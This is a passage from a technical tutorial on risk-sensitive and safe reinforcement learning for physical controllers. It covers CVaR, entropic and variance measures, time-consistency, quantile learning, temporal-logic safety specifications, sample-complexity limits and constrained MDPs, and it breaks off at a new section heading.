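- **Translation invariance.** Adding a fixed amount to every return adds the same amount to the score.
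- **Positive homogeneity.** Doubling every return doubles the score, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- **Subadditivity of risk.** The score of two returns added together is at least the sum of their separate scores, so diversifying never increases risk.

CVaR and EVaR have all four properties, but the variance-penalised return has only translation invariance. It fails monotonicity, as in the earlier example of the gamble that never loses, and it fails positive homogeneity because doubling every return quadruples the variance.

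VaR is not subadditive. Suppose an operator has two independent machines, each with the gamble of 12 or −20, and looks at the worst 8% of runs. The VaR of each machine is 12, because it fails only 5% of the time. But at least one of them fails 9.75% of the time, so the VaR of their total is −8, whereas subadditivity would require at least 24. An operator who checked the machines separately would conclude that neither was risky. CVaR gives −8 for each machine and −9 for the pair, which is better than the sum of −16 because the machines rarely fail together.

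The entropic measure is monotone and translation invariant but not homogeneous. Doubling the stakes of the original gamble lowers its score at β = 0.1 from 4.2 to about −10.4. This isn't obviously a defect, since a firm that can afford to lose 20 but not 40 should be more than twice as worried about the larger gamble. Coherence is most useful for ruling out measures that fail monotonicity and for combining risks from several sources. Coherent measures also offer some protection against wrong probabilities, because each one equals the worst expected value across a set of alternative distributions.

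### Why planning one step at a time fails

Most reinforcement learning relies on *dynamic programming*, which breaks a long problem into single steps. It works for the expected return because the value V of a state depends only on the next reward and the value of the next state:

V(x) = E[r + γV(x')]

The learner can therefore find the best action in each state without knowing how the run began. This generally isn't true when the risk measure applies to the whole return.

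Suppose half of all runs yield 20 immediately and end, while the other half reach a choice between the certain 10 and the gamble of 12 or −20. The engineer wants the highest CVaR over the worst 50% of runs. Before the run starts, the worst 50% are the runs that reach the choice, so the CVaR is their average, which is 10.4 with the gamble and 10 without it. The best plan is therefore to gamble. But once a run has reached the choice, the CVaR of the gamble over the worst 50% of possible continuations is only 8.8, so the certain 10 is better. The measure isn't *time-consistent*, because applying it again later in the run can change which plan is best.

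Limiting variance causes a similar problem. Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe a two-step task in which the first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the controller then chooses whether to collect another reward of 1. Always collecting it gives an average total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Collecting it only after a 0 gives a total of exactly 1 every time. A controller that must have zero variance therefore declines the second reward whenever it receives the first. A controller penalized by c times the variance does the same if c exceeds 2. Declining rewards after a good start may therefore be a sign of a variance penalty.

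Randomising between actions can also raise the average reward under a variance limit. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0, another gives a reward with mean 1 and variance 1, and the variance must not exceed 0.5. A controller that always chooses the same action can only use the first and gets 0, but one that randomly chooses the second in 29% of runs stays within the limit and averages 0.29.

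#### How hard the problem is

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that finding a policy that meets targets for both mean and variance is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They show that any method for finding such a policy could also solve the well-known puzzle of whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. For example, 3, 5 and 8 can be split this way because 3 + 5 = 8.

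The puzzle can be turned into a control problem using a system that ends immediately with a return of 0 in half of all runs. In the other half, it passes through one stage for each number, where the controller chooses to gain or lose that amount. Since half the runs return 0, the variance can be zero only if the gains and losses in the other half cancel exactly. Any policy with zero variance therefore solves the puzzle.

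The result concerns the worst case. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also give algorithms that are practical when the rewards are small whole numbers and the policy can use the reward accumulated so far. If the policy can use only the current state and time, the problem remains hard even with such rewards. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, which proposes its own algorithm, stated in 2025 that there was still no efficient approach to the problem.

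#### Adding the past to the state

If the best action depends on the reward so far, as it does in the two-step task, an engineer can make that reward part of the state. This is *state augmentation*. For CVaR it relies on a formula that Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, reproduces:

CVaR = max over b of { b − E[max(b − R, 0)]/α }

Here b is a target return, and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. For the original gamble and the worst 10%, a target of 12 gives an average shortfall of 0.05 × 32 = 1.6 and a value of 12 − 1.6/0.1 = −4. This is the CVaR, because 12 is the best target. Targets of 10 and 13 give lower values, −5 and −13.

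Once b is fixed, the shortfall is an ordinary expected cost. The planner includes the return still needed in the state and updates it after each reward r from b to (b − r)/γ. Ordinary dynamic programming then finds the policy with the smallest shortfall, and an outer search finds the best b. Farhi uses the same idea to maximise the probability of reaching a fixed target, such as arriving within a time budget when traffic is unpredictable. However, the return still needed can take any value, so even a system with a handful of states becomes a continuous problem.

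#### Nested measures

Another option is to apply a risk measure at every step instead of once to the whole return. Ma and Yu write such a nested measure as

R₁ + ρ₁(R₂ + ρ₂(R₃ + …))

where each ρ scores everything that comes after it. The result is time-consistent, and dynamic programming works as usual. However, the score depends on the order in which the rewards arrive, and it is hard to interpret.

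Nested CVaR can also be very cautious. Suppose a run has two independent steps, each of which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The CVaR of the total reward over the worst 10% of runs is 0.9, because most of those runs still succeed once. Nested CVaR with 10% at each step is 0, a total that occurs only when both steps fail, in 1% of runs. With ten steps, the probability that every step fails is one in ten billion. A user who chose 10% thinking of whole runs would get close to worst-case control.

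The entropic measure avoids this conflict. Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, the reward already collected is a common factor and doesn't affect which action is best. Without discounting, the recursion

V(x) = −(1/β) ln E[e^(−β(r + V(x')))]

gives the entropic score of the whole return. This convenience is a large part of its appeal in control, though few users have an intuitive sense of what β = 0.1 means.

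#### The flaw in a popular CVaR method

Some researchers tried tracking the risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1, instead of the return. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed that the popular version of this method for CVaR can give the wrong policy, no matter how finely the planner divides the range of risk levels.

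The method relies on the fact that the worst half of all runs contains some share of runs from each possible next state. The overall CVaR is therefore a weighted average of the CVaRs in those states, each at its own risk level. The correct shares are those that minimise this average, so for a fixed policy, a planner can calculate CVaR by minimising over the shares. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) calculates the risk level after each transition by multiplying the current level by a weight.

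The error comes from using the same recursion to find the best policy. The planner should fix a policy and then find the worst shares for it. The recursion instead finds the best action separately for every possible share and then minimises over the shares, as if the controller could see them before acting.

The earlier example illustrates the difference if the runs that end immediately return 11 instead of 20. As before, the measure is CVaR over the worst 50% of runs. If the controller takes the certain 10, the worst half consists of the runs that reach the choice, and the CVaR is 10. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the few runs that return −20 plus runs that return 11, and the CVaR is 9.45. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 10, even if the controller randomises.

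The recursion gives 10.2, which it reaches when runs with a choice make up 80% of the worst half. The risk level for the choice is then also 80%, at which the gamble and the certain 10 both have a CVaR of 10, so the total is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 11 = 10.2. Any other share gives a higher value, because the recursion switches to whichever action is better for that share. No real policy achieves 10.2, and because the two actions tie, a planner could choose the gamble and end up with a true CVaR of 9.45.

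Hau and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers missed the problem because the method works for evaluating a fixed policy. They list several published algorithms that rely on the method, and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. They find similar problems with EVaR, but prove that a risk-level method works for VaR. Methods that track the accumulated reward are also unaffected. An engineer with a controller built using the flawed method can simulate it and calculate the CVaR of the returns. If this is clearly below the value the planner computed, the recursion may be the cause.

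### Learning a distribution instead of an average

All of these planning methods need the probabilities. A learner without a model has to estimate the distribution of returns from experience, which is the aim of *distributional reinforcement learning*. One common method is quantile regression:

1. For each action, a neural network outputs N numbers, which estimate the return at N evenly spaced quantiles. With N = 32, the lowest is at 1.6% and the highest at 98.4%.
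2. The controller takes an action, and the learner records the reward and the next state.
3. The learner chooses an action for the next state, multiplies that action's N estimates by γ and adds the reward. This gives N targets, which represent the range of returns that might follow.
4. The learner moves every estimate towards the targets, but with unequal weights. For the 10% quantile, a target above the estimate has a weight of 0.1 and a target below it has a weight of 0.9. The two pulls balance when nine times as many targets lie above the estimate as below it, which is the definition of the 10% quantile.
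5. To act on the tail, the controller averages the lowest few estimates for each action and takes the action with the highest average.

Even a perfectly trained network has limited resolution. With 32 quantiles, two estimates for the original gamble would be −20 and the other 30 would be 12. Their average is 10.0, so the gamble's advantage over the certain 10 disappears. The lowest three estimates average −9.3, while the true CVaR for the worst 3/32 of runs is −5.1.

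Acting on the tail in this way also has the time-consistency problem. With a level of 50%, the controller in the earlier example would take the certain 10, although the best plan for the whole run was to gamble. To optimise the CVaR of the whole return, the learner would again have to add the remaining target to the state.

#### An experiment with a wheeled robot

*Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) trains a simulated two-wheeled robot to visit as many goals as possible while avoiding ten obstacles and ten restricted areas. The robot's network learns 32 quantiles of the cost for each action. It takes the action with the lowest average cost and accounts for the tail of the distribution through a separate penalty on safety violations.

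To calculate the penalty, the learner replaces each violation cost in a recorded batch with a small bell curve, which produces a smooth distribution. It then finds the average cost beyond the 90th or 95th percentile (the CVaR) and penalises the squared difference between this average and a threshold.

Over 100 test episodes, the robot reached 239 goals without the penalty, 329 with a penalty on the average violation cost and 448 with the CVaR penalty. Performance improved greatly, but the evidence for better safety is weak. The average violation cost was 0.05 without a penalty, 0.06 with the penalty on the average and 0.05 with the CVaR penalty, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The 90th and 95th percentiles gave identical results, so there is no sign that the degree of risk aversion mattered.

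Enwerem and colleagues write the training loss with a CVaR penalty that depends on recorded costs and not on the network's weights, so it isn't clear how the penalty would affect learning. They also describe CVaR at the 50th percentile as risk-neutral, although by their definition it would be the average of the worst half of costs. Their five random seeds varied the test episodes, not the training runs, so differences between training runs could explain some of the improvement.

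The loss function may matter too. Like many quantile methods, it uses squared errors below a threshold and absolute errors above it, which makes training smoother. Unequally weighted absolute errors produce quantiles, but squared errors with the same weights produce *expectiles*, which depend on how far away the targets are as well as how many lie on each side. The threshold was 1, and the reported losses suggest typical errors of a few hundredths, so the network probably learned something closer to expectiles.

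### Why the tail needs so much data

A learner that estimates the CVaR of the worst 1% from 1,000 runs uses only ten of them. A smaller tail includes fewer runs, so the confidence interval is wider. A small batch may contain no bad runs. If 5% of runs fail, the probability that a batch includes at least one failure is 34% with eight runs and 81% with 32.

Tail objectives can also prevent a learner from learning from its successes. Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. As long as it fails in at least 10% of runs, the worst 10% all return 0, so the CVaR is also 0. Raising the success rate from 5% to 85% doesn't change the objective, so training on it alone doesn't reinforce the actions that worked.

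One answer is to start with the average over all runs and gradually shrink the tail. In the goal task, a learner that succeeds in 20% of runs gets a useful signal only if the tail includes more than 80% of runs. As it improves, the engineer can lower that figure to 10%. If the learner trains in simulation, the engineer can also simulate bad conditions more often than they occur and reweight the runs to correct for this. For example, if storms affect 1% of real runs, the engineer can simulate them in half of all runs and give each stormy run a weight of 0.02. This only works if the engineer knows which conditions are dangerous and how common they are. A third option is to learn the whole distribution of outcomes. Every run then contributes to learning, but rare outcomes still appear rarely.

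#### SteinGate

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checks whether recent costs still resemble a reference distribution that the user has declared safe. It avoids estimating the tail directly because the distribution of costs shifts every time the learner updates its policy, so a tail estimate may be out of date before there are enough runs to make it reliable.

The learner first divides the total cost of each episode by the permitted budget and replaces anything above 1 with 1. The reference consists of a minimum share of episodes with no cost, a maximum share at or over the budget, and a smooth curve for the costs in between. Each share adds to the discrepancy only if it is worse than the reference. If the reference requires 60% of episodes to have no cost and allows 2% at or over the budget, and the actual figures are 50% and 5%, the discrepancy from the shares is 0.10 +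 0.03 = 0.13.

For the costs in between, SteinGate uses *Stein discrepancy*, which needs samples from the current policy but no formula for their distribution. It uses expressions that average zero when the samples come from the reference distribution. For example, 1 − c² averages zero when the reference is a standard normal. If the observed average is far from zero, the samples must come from another distribution. SteinGate checks a large family of such expressions at once.

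The learner multiplies the total discrepancy by a weight and adds the risk of the reference. If the result is within the user's limit, the learner tries only to increase the reward in the next update. Otherwise, it tries only to reduce the cost. Because it never pursues both in the same update, a high reward can't outweigh a violation.

Chemingui and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to reach goals or drive in circles without exceeding a cost limit of 25. They compared it with CPO, which limits the average cost and supplies SteinGate's update steps; with EVO, which fits a statistical model to extreme costs; and with Simmer, which adds the remaining budget to the state and adjusts it during training. The table gives the share of episodes within the limit during the last fifth of training, followed by the average return of those episodes.

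| Task | CPO | EVO | Simmer | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | 26%, 19.2 | 99%, 3.7 | 86%, 12.3 | 99%, 9.8 |
| Point robot, circle | 78%, 47.2 | 99%, 44.3 | 92%, 40.8 | 99%, 46.2 |
| Car, goals | 26%, 22.9 | 99.7%, 3.2 | 70%, 15.6 | 99.8%, 12.7 |
| Car, circle | 58%, 18.2 | 99.5%, 15.6 | 98%, 14.5 | 99.7%, 16.8 |

SteinGate was about as safe as EVO in all four tasks and earned higher returns, nearly four times as high in the car's goal task. The comparison with CPO is less informative because CPO limits the average cost, which it can do while still exceeding the limit in many episodes. Chemingui and colleagues write that SteinGate consistently earned more than Simmer, but SteinGate earned less in both goal tasks, although it stayed within the limit much more often.

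Because SteinGate replaces every cost above the budget with 1, an episode that exceeds the budget by 1% counts the same as one that exceeds it a hundredfold. The check therefore limits how often episodes exceed the budget but not by how much, which makes it closer to VaR than to CVaR. It would suit a system where all overruns are equally unacceptable. If the size of the overrun matters, the engineer needs to measure it separately.

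The reference also has to be one that some policy can match. Otherwise, the learner may keep reducing cost and never start on the task. Chemingui and colleagues suggest treating this as a sign that the reference is too strict, but the same behaviour can mean that the policy is unsafe. They found that the method still worked with only eight cost samples per update, though results varied more than with 32.

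### How much data is enough?

Few risk-sensitive learning methods have guarantees on how much data they need. In *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026) provide one for the entropic measure, applied to the long-run cost of a system that never stops. They believe it is the first for learning without a model in this setting.

The algorithms use the entropic recursion in its exponential form, where it becomes a multiplication. Applying this recursion repeatedly makes the values grow or shrink by a constant factor, from which the long-run cost can be calculated. The learner estimates one application of the recursion from a stretch of experience, rescales the values to keep them in a manageable range, and repeats. One version evaluates a fixed policy, and another, a form of Q-learning, finds the best policy.

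The number of samples needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as much data. Ordinary estimates of an average improve at the same rate, which suggests that risk aversion doesn't inherently make learning slower as the required accuracy increases.

The constants are much less favourable. The guarantee requires the learner to reduce its step size as risk aversion increases, by a factor of e raised to twice the product of the risk parameter and the largest cost per step. If that product is 5, the factor is about 22,000. Another constant for Q-learning grows exponentially with the number of states in the worst case. Mirza and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the guarantee conservative. These are upper bounds, so a learner may need far less data in practice, but an engineer can't use them to estimate realistically how much data a large system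 will need.

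## Stating which states and behaviours are unsafe

A limit on categorical risk is only useful if a computer can check whether a run violated it. For example, "Don't let the tank overflow" has to be written as a condition on measured quantities, and someone has to decide how often, if ever, to allow violations.

### Forbidden states

The simplest kind of requirement is a set of forbidden states, such as the error states in Geibel and Wysotzki's definition of risk. Engineers usually describe the set with a function c that is positive when the state is forbidden. In the earlier tank example, if y is the distance in metres between the level and its target, then c = y − 0.4, and the tank is safe as long as c ≤ 0. Brunke and colleagues use the same form for limits on the controller's commands, such as how far a valve can open.

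Someone has to specify the set of unsafe states and behaviours before learning starts. As *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* points out, a learner that explores at random without prior knowledge has to visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable.

### Requirements over time

Some requirements concern the order or timing of events, so no single state shows whether a run met them. Suppose a robot has to reach its charger before its battery is empty. An engineer who later finds the robot with a flat battery can't tell from that state alone whether it reached the charger first.

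*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) can express such requirements. Its basic elements are propositions that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is at the charger". A formula combines them using "and", "or", "not" (¬), "implies" (→) and four operators:

- **X a**: a is true at the next step.
- **G a**: a is true now and at every later step.
- **F a**: a is true now or at some later step.
- **a U b**: b eventually becomes true, and a is true at every step until then.

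In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write three standard test tasks as formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), where G means "always" and F means "eventually". Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, driving a car to a goal is F goal, and swinging up a pendulum and keeping it upright is F G up.

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) replaces the propositions with inequalities between measured quantities and gives each operator a time window. For example, F[0,3] means "at some point from now to three steps ahead". The table translates three requirements into both logics, where b is the battery charge in percent and d is the robot's distance from the charger in metres.

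| Requirement | LTL | STL |
|---|---|---|
| The level stays within 0.4 m of the target | G safe | G[0,1000] (y ≤ 0.4) |
| The robot reaches the charger before its battery is empty | (¬empty) U charger | (b > 0) U[0,200] (d < 0.5) |
| Whenever the level is more than 0.3 m off, it returns to within 0.1 m in three steps | G (high → (X near or XX near or XXX near)) | G[0,1000] (y > 0.3 → F[0,3] (y < 0.1)) |

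The time windows also make the requirements easier to check. Without them, a finite log can show that a machine broke a G requirement, but not that it will always keep it. A finite log can also show that a machine met an F requirement, but not that it never will. If every operator has a window, a long enough log shows whether the machine met the requirement.

A correct translation can still differ from what the engineer wanted. A robot that charges in the morning and goes flat in the afternoon satisfies the charger formula, because the formula only concerns the first visit. If the battery should never go flat, the right formula is G ¬empty.

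### Tracking progress with an automaton

A controller that chooses actions from the current state alone can't follow a requirement that depends on the past. The usual solution is an *automaton*, a small machine that reads the propositions at each step and records how far the run has got. The charger requirement needs three automaton states:

- **Waiting.** The run starts here and stays here while the robot is away from the charger with some charge left.
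- **Done.** The automaton moves here from "waiting" when the robot reaches the charger, and stays.
- **Failed.** The automaton moves here from "waiting" if the battery is empty and the robot isn't at the charger, and stays.

The engineer then adds the automaton's state to the robot's state. In this combined system, called the *product*, the requirement is to reach "done", and "failed" is an ordinary forbidden state. The policy can also act differently in the same physical situation, depending on the automaton's state. With 5% charge, the robot should head for the charger if the automaton is at "waiting", but the requirement no longer matters if the automaton is at "done".

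Programs can construct a suitable automaton for any LTL formula. For some formulas, such as G F charger ("keep returning to the charger"), a run never reaches a point where it has succeeded, so the automaton accepts a run if it visits certain states infinitely often.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way to learn from such requirements. The engineer translates the formula into an automaton, forms the product, attaches rewards to its transitions, and runs a standard learning algorithm. A *reward machine* is a related automaton that outputs the rewards itself, so they can depend on past events. Because the engineer knows the automaton in advance, one real step can train the policy for several automaton states at once. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026)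 uses knowledge of the formula in this way, which it calls counterfactual imagining, to learn from fewer samples.

### Scoring how well a run meets a requirement

Since STL works with quantities, it can also measure by how much a run satisfies or breaks a formula. This *robustness score* is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it breaks it. The calculation follows the structure of the formula:

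1. An inequality scores its margin. For y < 0.4, this is 0.4 − y.
2. "Not" reverses the sign.
3. "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.
4. G takes the lowest score in its time window, and F takes the highest.

Suppose the level's distance from the target over six steps is 0.05, 0.20, 0.35, 0.25, 0.18 and 0.12 m. The score for the requirement to stay within 0.4 m is the smallest margin, which is 0.05 m at the third step. The requirement would still be satisfied under any disturbance that changed each value by less than 0.05 m.

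The recovery requirement is scored differently. "High implies a return" is equivalent to "not high, or a return", so its score is the higher of the scores for those two parts. At the third step, "not high" scores 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05, and the best score for a return in the next three steps is 0.1 − 0.12 = −0.02. The higher score is −0.02, so the tank missed the requirement by 2 cm.

A learner can maximise the score, but it isn't a sum of rewards. For a G requirement it is a minimum over the run, so the learner has to include the lowest margin so far in the state, much as a CVaR learner includes the return still needed. The score also depends on units. In the charger formula it compares percent of charge with metres of distance, and measuring the distance in centimetres could change which of two runs ranks higher. Engineers therefore need to scale the quantities first. The score of a G requirement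 reflects only the worst moment, so a run with one near miss can score the same as a run with a hundred.

### How strict the limit is

Brunke and colleagues define three levels of safety:

- **Level III**: c ≤ 0 at every step, with certainty.
- **Level II**: c ≤ 0 at each step with at least a stated probability. This is a *chance constraint*.
- **Level I**: the design encourages c ≤ 0, either through a penalty for exceeding it or through a limit on the expected total of c over a run.

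A single controller may use several levels. For example, the range of a valve is a hard limit, while the limit on how full the tank gets may be softer.

No controller can achieve level III for the tank as modelled, because normally distributed noise has no maximum. The engineer would have to assume a limit on how much the inflow can change, and the guarantee would hold only if that assumption is right.

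#### Limits on the average

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still sometimes fail badly. Suppose the cost is the number of steps in a 1,000-step run that the system spends outside its safe range, and the average must not exceed 25. A policy that spends 20 steps outside the range in every run meets this limit. So does a policy that never leaves the range in 98% of runs but spends all 1,000 steps outside it in the other 2%, because its average is also 20.

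The expected total can also hide violations within a run. If c is y − 0.4, it is negative whenever the tank is safe, so three steps exactly on target contribute −1.2 and cancel out one step with the level 1.6 m from the target. Replacing negative values of c with zero prevents this.

A limit on the CVaR of a cost c is stricter than a chance constraint. Akella and colleagues note that if the CVaR over the worst 5% of cases is at most zero, c is at most zero in at least 95% of cases. The CVaR limit also accounts for how large the violations are.

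#### Per step or per run

Level II applies to each step separately. In the tank with k = 0.5 and no delay, the probability of being outside the limits at a given step is 0.00053, which meets a per-step requirement of 99.9%. The probability of leaving the limits at least once in 1,000 steps is much higher. By the *union bound*, this probability is at most the sum of the per-step probabilities, 1,000 × 0.00053 = 0.53. If the steps were independent, it would be 1 − (1 − 0.00053)^1000, or about 0.41. The true probability is slightly lower than 0.41 because a high level tends to persist, so violations cluster.

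The per-step figure is consistent with very different shares of failed runs. If the level stayed outside the limits throughout every failed run, only about one run in 1,900 would fail. If no run had more than one violation, 53% would. An operator who has to shut down after any violation would much prefer the first case.

To limit the probability of a violation over the whole run, an engineer can divide the allowed probability among the steps. A 1% limit over 1,000 steps becomes 0.001% per step. This is always sufficient, though often stricter than necessary. The same reasoning applies to several constraints at once, since Brunke and colleagues give each constraint its own probability.

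No controller can meet the 1% limit in this tank. The next disturbance always has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, so the probability of leaving the level limits can't fall below 0.000063 per step, or about 6% for the run. The engineer would have to widen the level limits, steady the inflow or accept a higher risk. Over an unlimited run, the level eventually leaves the limits under every controller. The formula G safe then has a probability of zero for all of them, so a learner can't use it to rank them. A requirement for such a system should therefore include a horizon, such as the time between inspections.

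#### What discounting hides

Brunke and colleagues allow the total constraint cost to be discounted, as rewards usually are, which makes late violations count for little. Suppose a crash costs 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A controller that crashes at step 10 in 1% of runs has an expected discounted cost of 0.0090. A controller that crashes at step 500 in every run has a cost of 0.0066. Both satisfy a limit of 0.01, and a learner that minimised the cost would choose the controller that always crashes.

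Discounting distorts goals in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard methods give a run a score of γ^k if it first reaches its target at step k. With γ = 0.99, a route that succeeds 90% of the time in 10 steps scores 0.81, while one that always succeeds in 30 steps scores 0.74, so the learner takes the less reliable route.

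Raising γ above about 0.995 would correct this choice. But if the quick route succeeded 99.9% of the time, γ would have to exceed 0.99995. The right value depends on probabilities that the learner doesn't know. Alur and colleagues found the same weakness in published methods for turning LTL requirements into rewards. These methods preserve the best policy only if a parameter is close enough to 1.

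They also prove that no general translation from LTL into discounted rewards preserves the best policies if the system stays the same. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, cite this work as ruling out any reduction from reachability to discounted rewards that preserves the best policy. That claim goes further than the 2021 paper, which left open whether a reduction that changes the system could preserve the best policy.

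### What a learner can guarantee

A *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee gives the number of samples after which, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner will have a policy within ε of the best one. Such guarantees exist for discounted rewards, but Yang and colleagues prove that they exist for an LTL formula only if it is *finitary*, meaning that a fixed number of steps always decides whether a run satisfies it. "The level is safe for the next 100 steps" is finitary, but G safe and F charger are not.

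The proof uses two systems. In each, a machine starts in a waiting state and has two actions. One moves it to a goal with probability p, and the other moves it to a trap with probability p. Otherwise it stays where it is. The systems differ only in which action leads to the goal. A policy that always chooses that action eventually reaches the goal with certainty, however small p is.

Until the machine leaves the waiting state, the learner can't tell which system it is in, and no policy is close to the best in both. The probability of seeing nothing useful in N attempts is at least (1 − p)^N. This leads to a minimum number of samples:

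N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.05, the minimum is 22 samples if p is 0.1, 2,302 if p is 0.001 and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p could be smaller still, no number of samples is enough for every system. Yang and colleagues tested several published algorithms on the two systems with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the algorithms needed more samples as p got smaller.

Discounting avoids the problem by making slow success almost worthless. If p is one in a million and γ is 0.99, always choosing the right action is worth only about 0.0001. The wrong action is worth 0, so either choice is good enough for any reasonable ε.

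Alur and colleagues independently prove the result for safety requirements, using two systems that each offer two places to stay. In each system, one place is always safe, while the other becomes unsafe with probability δ at each step. (This δ is not the confidence level above.) The safe place in one system is the bad place in the other. The systems' probabilities differ by at most δ, but the best policy for one is certain to fail eventually in the other. If δ is one in a million, a learner that watches the bad place for 1,000 steps will probably see nothing wrong.

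#### What the result assumes

These worst-case results rule out a single sample size that works for every system with a given number of states and actions when nothing is known about the probabilities beforehand. They show that nobody can say in advance how many samples will be enough, not that learning will fail on a particular robot. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that existing algorithms often work well in practice and suggest that realistic systems may have structure that makes learning easier. But a better simulator wouldn't remove the limit, because Yang and colleagues' proof holds even if the learner can sample any action from any state any number of times.

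Extra knowledge can restore the guarantee. If the engineer knows the smallest nonzero transition probability, a learner can calculate how many samples it needs to see every possible transition. Knowing which transitions are possible can also suffice. For a physical machine, however, the engineer often has no lower bound on the probability of a rare fault.

#### Finite horizons and other substitutes

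The simplest substitute is a finite horizon. If the two places to stay differ in risk by one in a million per step, choosing the wrong one for 1,000 steps adds about 0.1 percentage points to the probability of failure, so a learner that can't tell them apart does little harm. A finite horizon often suits real machines, which are inspected or repaired at intervals. But nothing after the horizon counts, so a controller may leave the tank at 0.39 m on the last step. The engineer should therefore also limit the final state.

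Another substitute is to discount the logic itself, so that later events count for less. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) gives a PAC algorithm for this version of LTL. Its guarantee applies to the discounted formula, so an engineer still has to check the undiscounted probability of a violation. *Geometric LTL* gives each operator a random time limit, which has a similar effect. A third approach keeps the original formula but reports whatever accuracy the learner has achieved, which may be none in the worst case.

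A learner can also give up any bound on sample size and aim only to reach an optimal policy eventually. Alur and colleagues listed this as an open problem for LTL in 2021, and later work has solved it. Palasamudram and colleagues use a learner that runs in stages. At stage k, it assumes that the smallest transition probability is 1/2^k and sets ε and δ to the same value. Once the assumed probability is low enough, the PAC guarantee applies at every later stage. Because the values of δ have a finite sum, only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage onwards every policy the learner returns is optimal. The user can't tell when that stage has arrived, because it depends on the unknown probabilities.

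Chang and Bansal's algorithm converges without estimating the transition probabilities. It is ordinary Q-learning without a discount, with values fixed at 1 for target states and 0 for other final states. It stores one estimate for each pair of state and action, whereas earlier methods need one for each combination of state, action and possible next state. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 10,000 numbers instead of up to 10 million. The proof replaces the discount factor with the expected time until a run ends, so it requires that no policy can keep a run going for ever. Engineers can meet this requirement by merging each region where a run could stay for ever into a single state, but to find those regions they need to know which transitions are possible.

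### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

One objection to forbidden sets and formulas is that a binary label ignores severity. A tank level of 0.41 m and a burst tank both count as unsafe, so the label doesn't steer a learner that can't avoid a violation towards the milder one. The label may also leave out some hazards.

Graded costs address the problem of severity. Akella and colleagues give the example of a robot among obstacles, where the cost is the negative of its distance from the nearest one. The cost rises smoothly as the robot approaches an obstacle, and limiting its CVaR restricts the closest approaches. A robustness score does the same for a requirement over time. But both measure distance from a boundary rather than harm. Coming 10 cm too close to a wall is much less serious than coming 10 cm too close to a person. The engineer has to specify that difference, for instance by giving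 people a larger margin or a separate cost.

Grading also reintroduces the trade-offs that a categorical limit was meant to prevent. Using several limits can avoid this. For example, the tank might be allowed to go beyond 0.4 m in 10% of runs but beyond 0.6 m in only one run in a million. Each label is still binary, but together they distinguish a minor violation from a severe one without assigning a numerical penalty to either.

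Graded costs and robustness scores don't help with a hazard that the formula omits. If the formula covers only the level, a run that sends scalding liquid downstream can still get a perfect score. *Hazard analysis* is the usual way to look for such omissions. In one common form, a hazard and operability study, a team takes each function of the machine and asks what would happen if it were absent, excessive, insufficient, reversed or late. For the tank's outflow valve, considering "excessive" might reveal that too much flow floods the equipment downstream, which calls for another formula. Considering "late" would point to the delay that made k = 1 unstable, which is an error in the model that a new formula wouldn't fix.

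The team should also ask how a controller could satisfy each formula without doing what they intended. For example, if the valve must close within three steps of an alarm, a run in which the alarm never sounds satisfies the requirement, even if a broken sensor kept it silent. If the level sensor reads 5 cm low, the check will pass runs in which the level went above its limit. Hazard analysis can't show that the list of requirements is complete, so engineers need to revise the list when an accident or near miss satisfied every formula.

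## Keeping a learning controller out of unsafe states

There are two main ways to keep a learning controller out of states that an engineer has specified as unsafe. One is to train the policy under a constraint, so that it learns to avoid those states. The other is to add a *safety filter*, which checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any it can't certify as safe. Constrained training can work without a model of the machine, but the policy often violates the constraint during training. A filter can protect the machine from the first step, but how well it does so depends on the model it uses.

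### Training under a constraint

The standard formulation is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, plus a cost for each step and a limit d on the expected total cost. If V(π) is the expected return of a policy and C(π) its expected total cost, the learner has to

maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

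Many methods remove the constraint by charging the learner for cost at a price λ, called the *Lagrange multiplier*. The objective then becomes the *Lagrangian*:

V(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The learner adjusts the policy to increase this quantity at the current price, and then adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

Here η is a step size. The penalty weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. This procedure, called a *primal-dual* method, in effect automates the search for a suitable penalty.

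#### Why the learner breaks the limit

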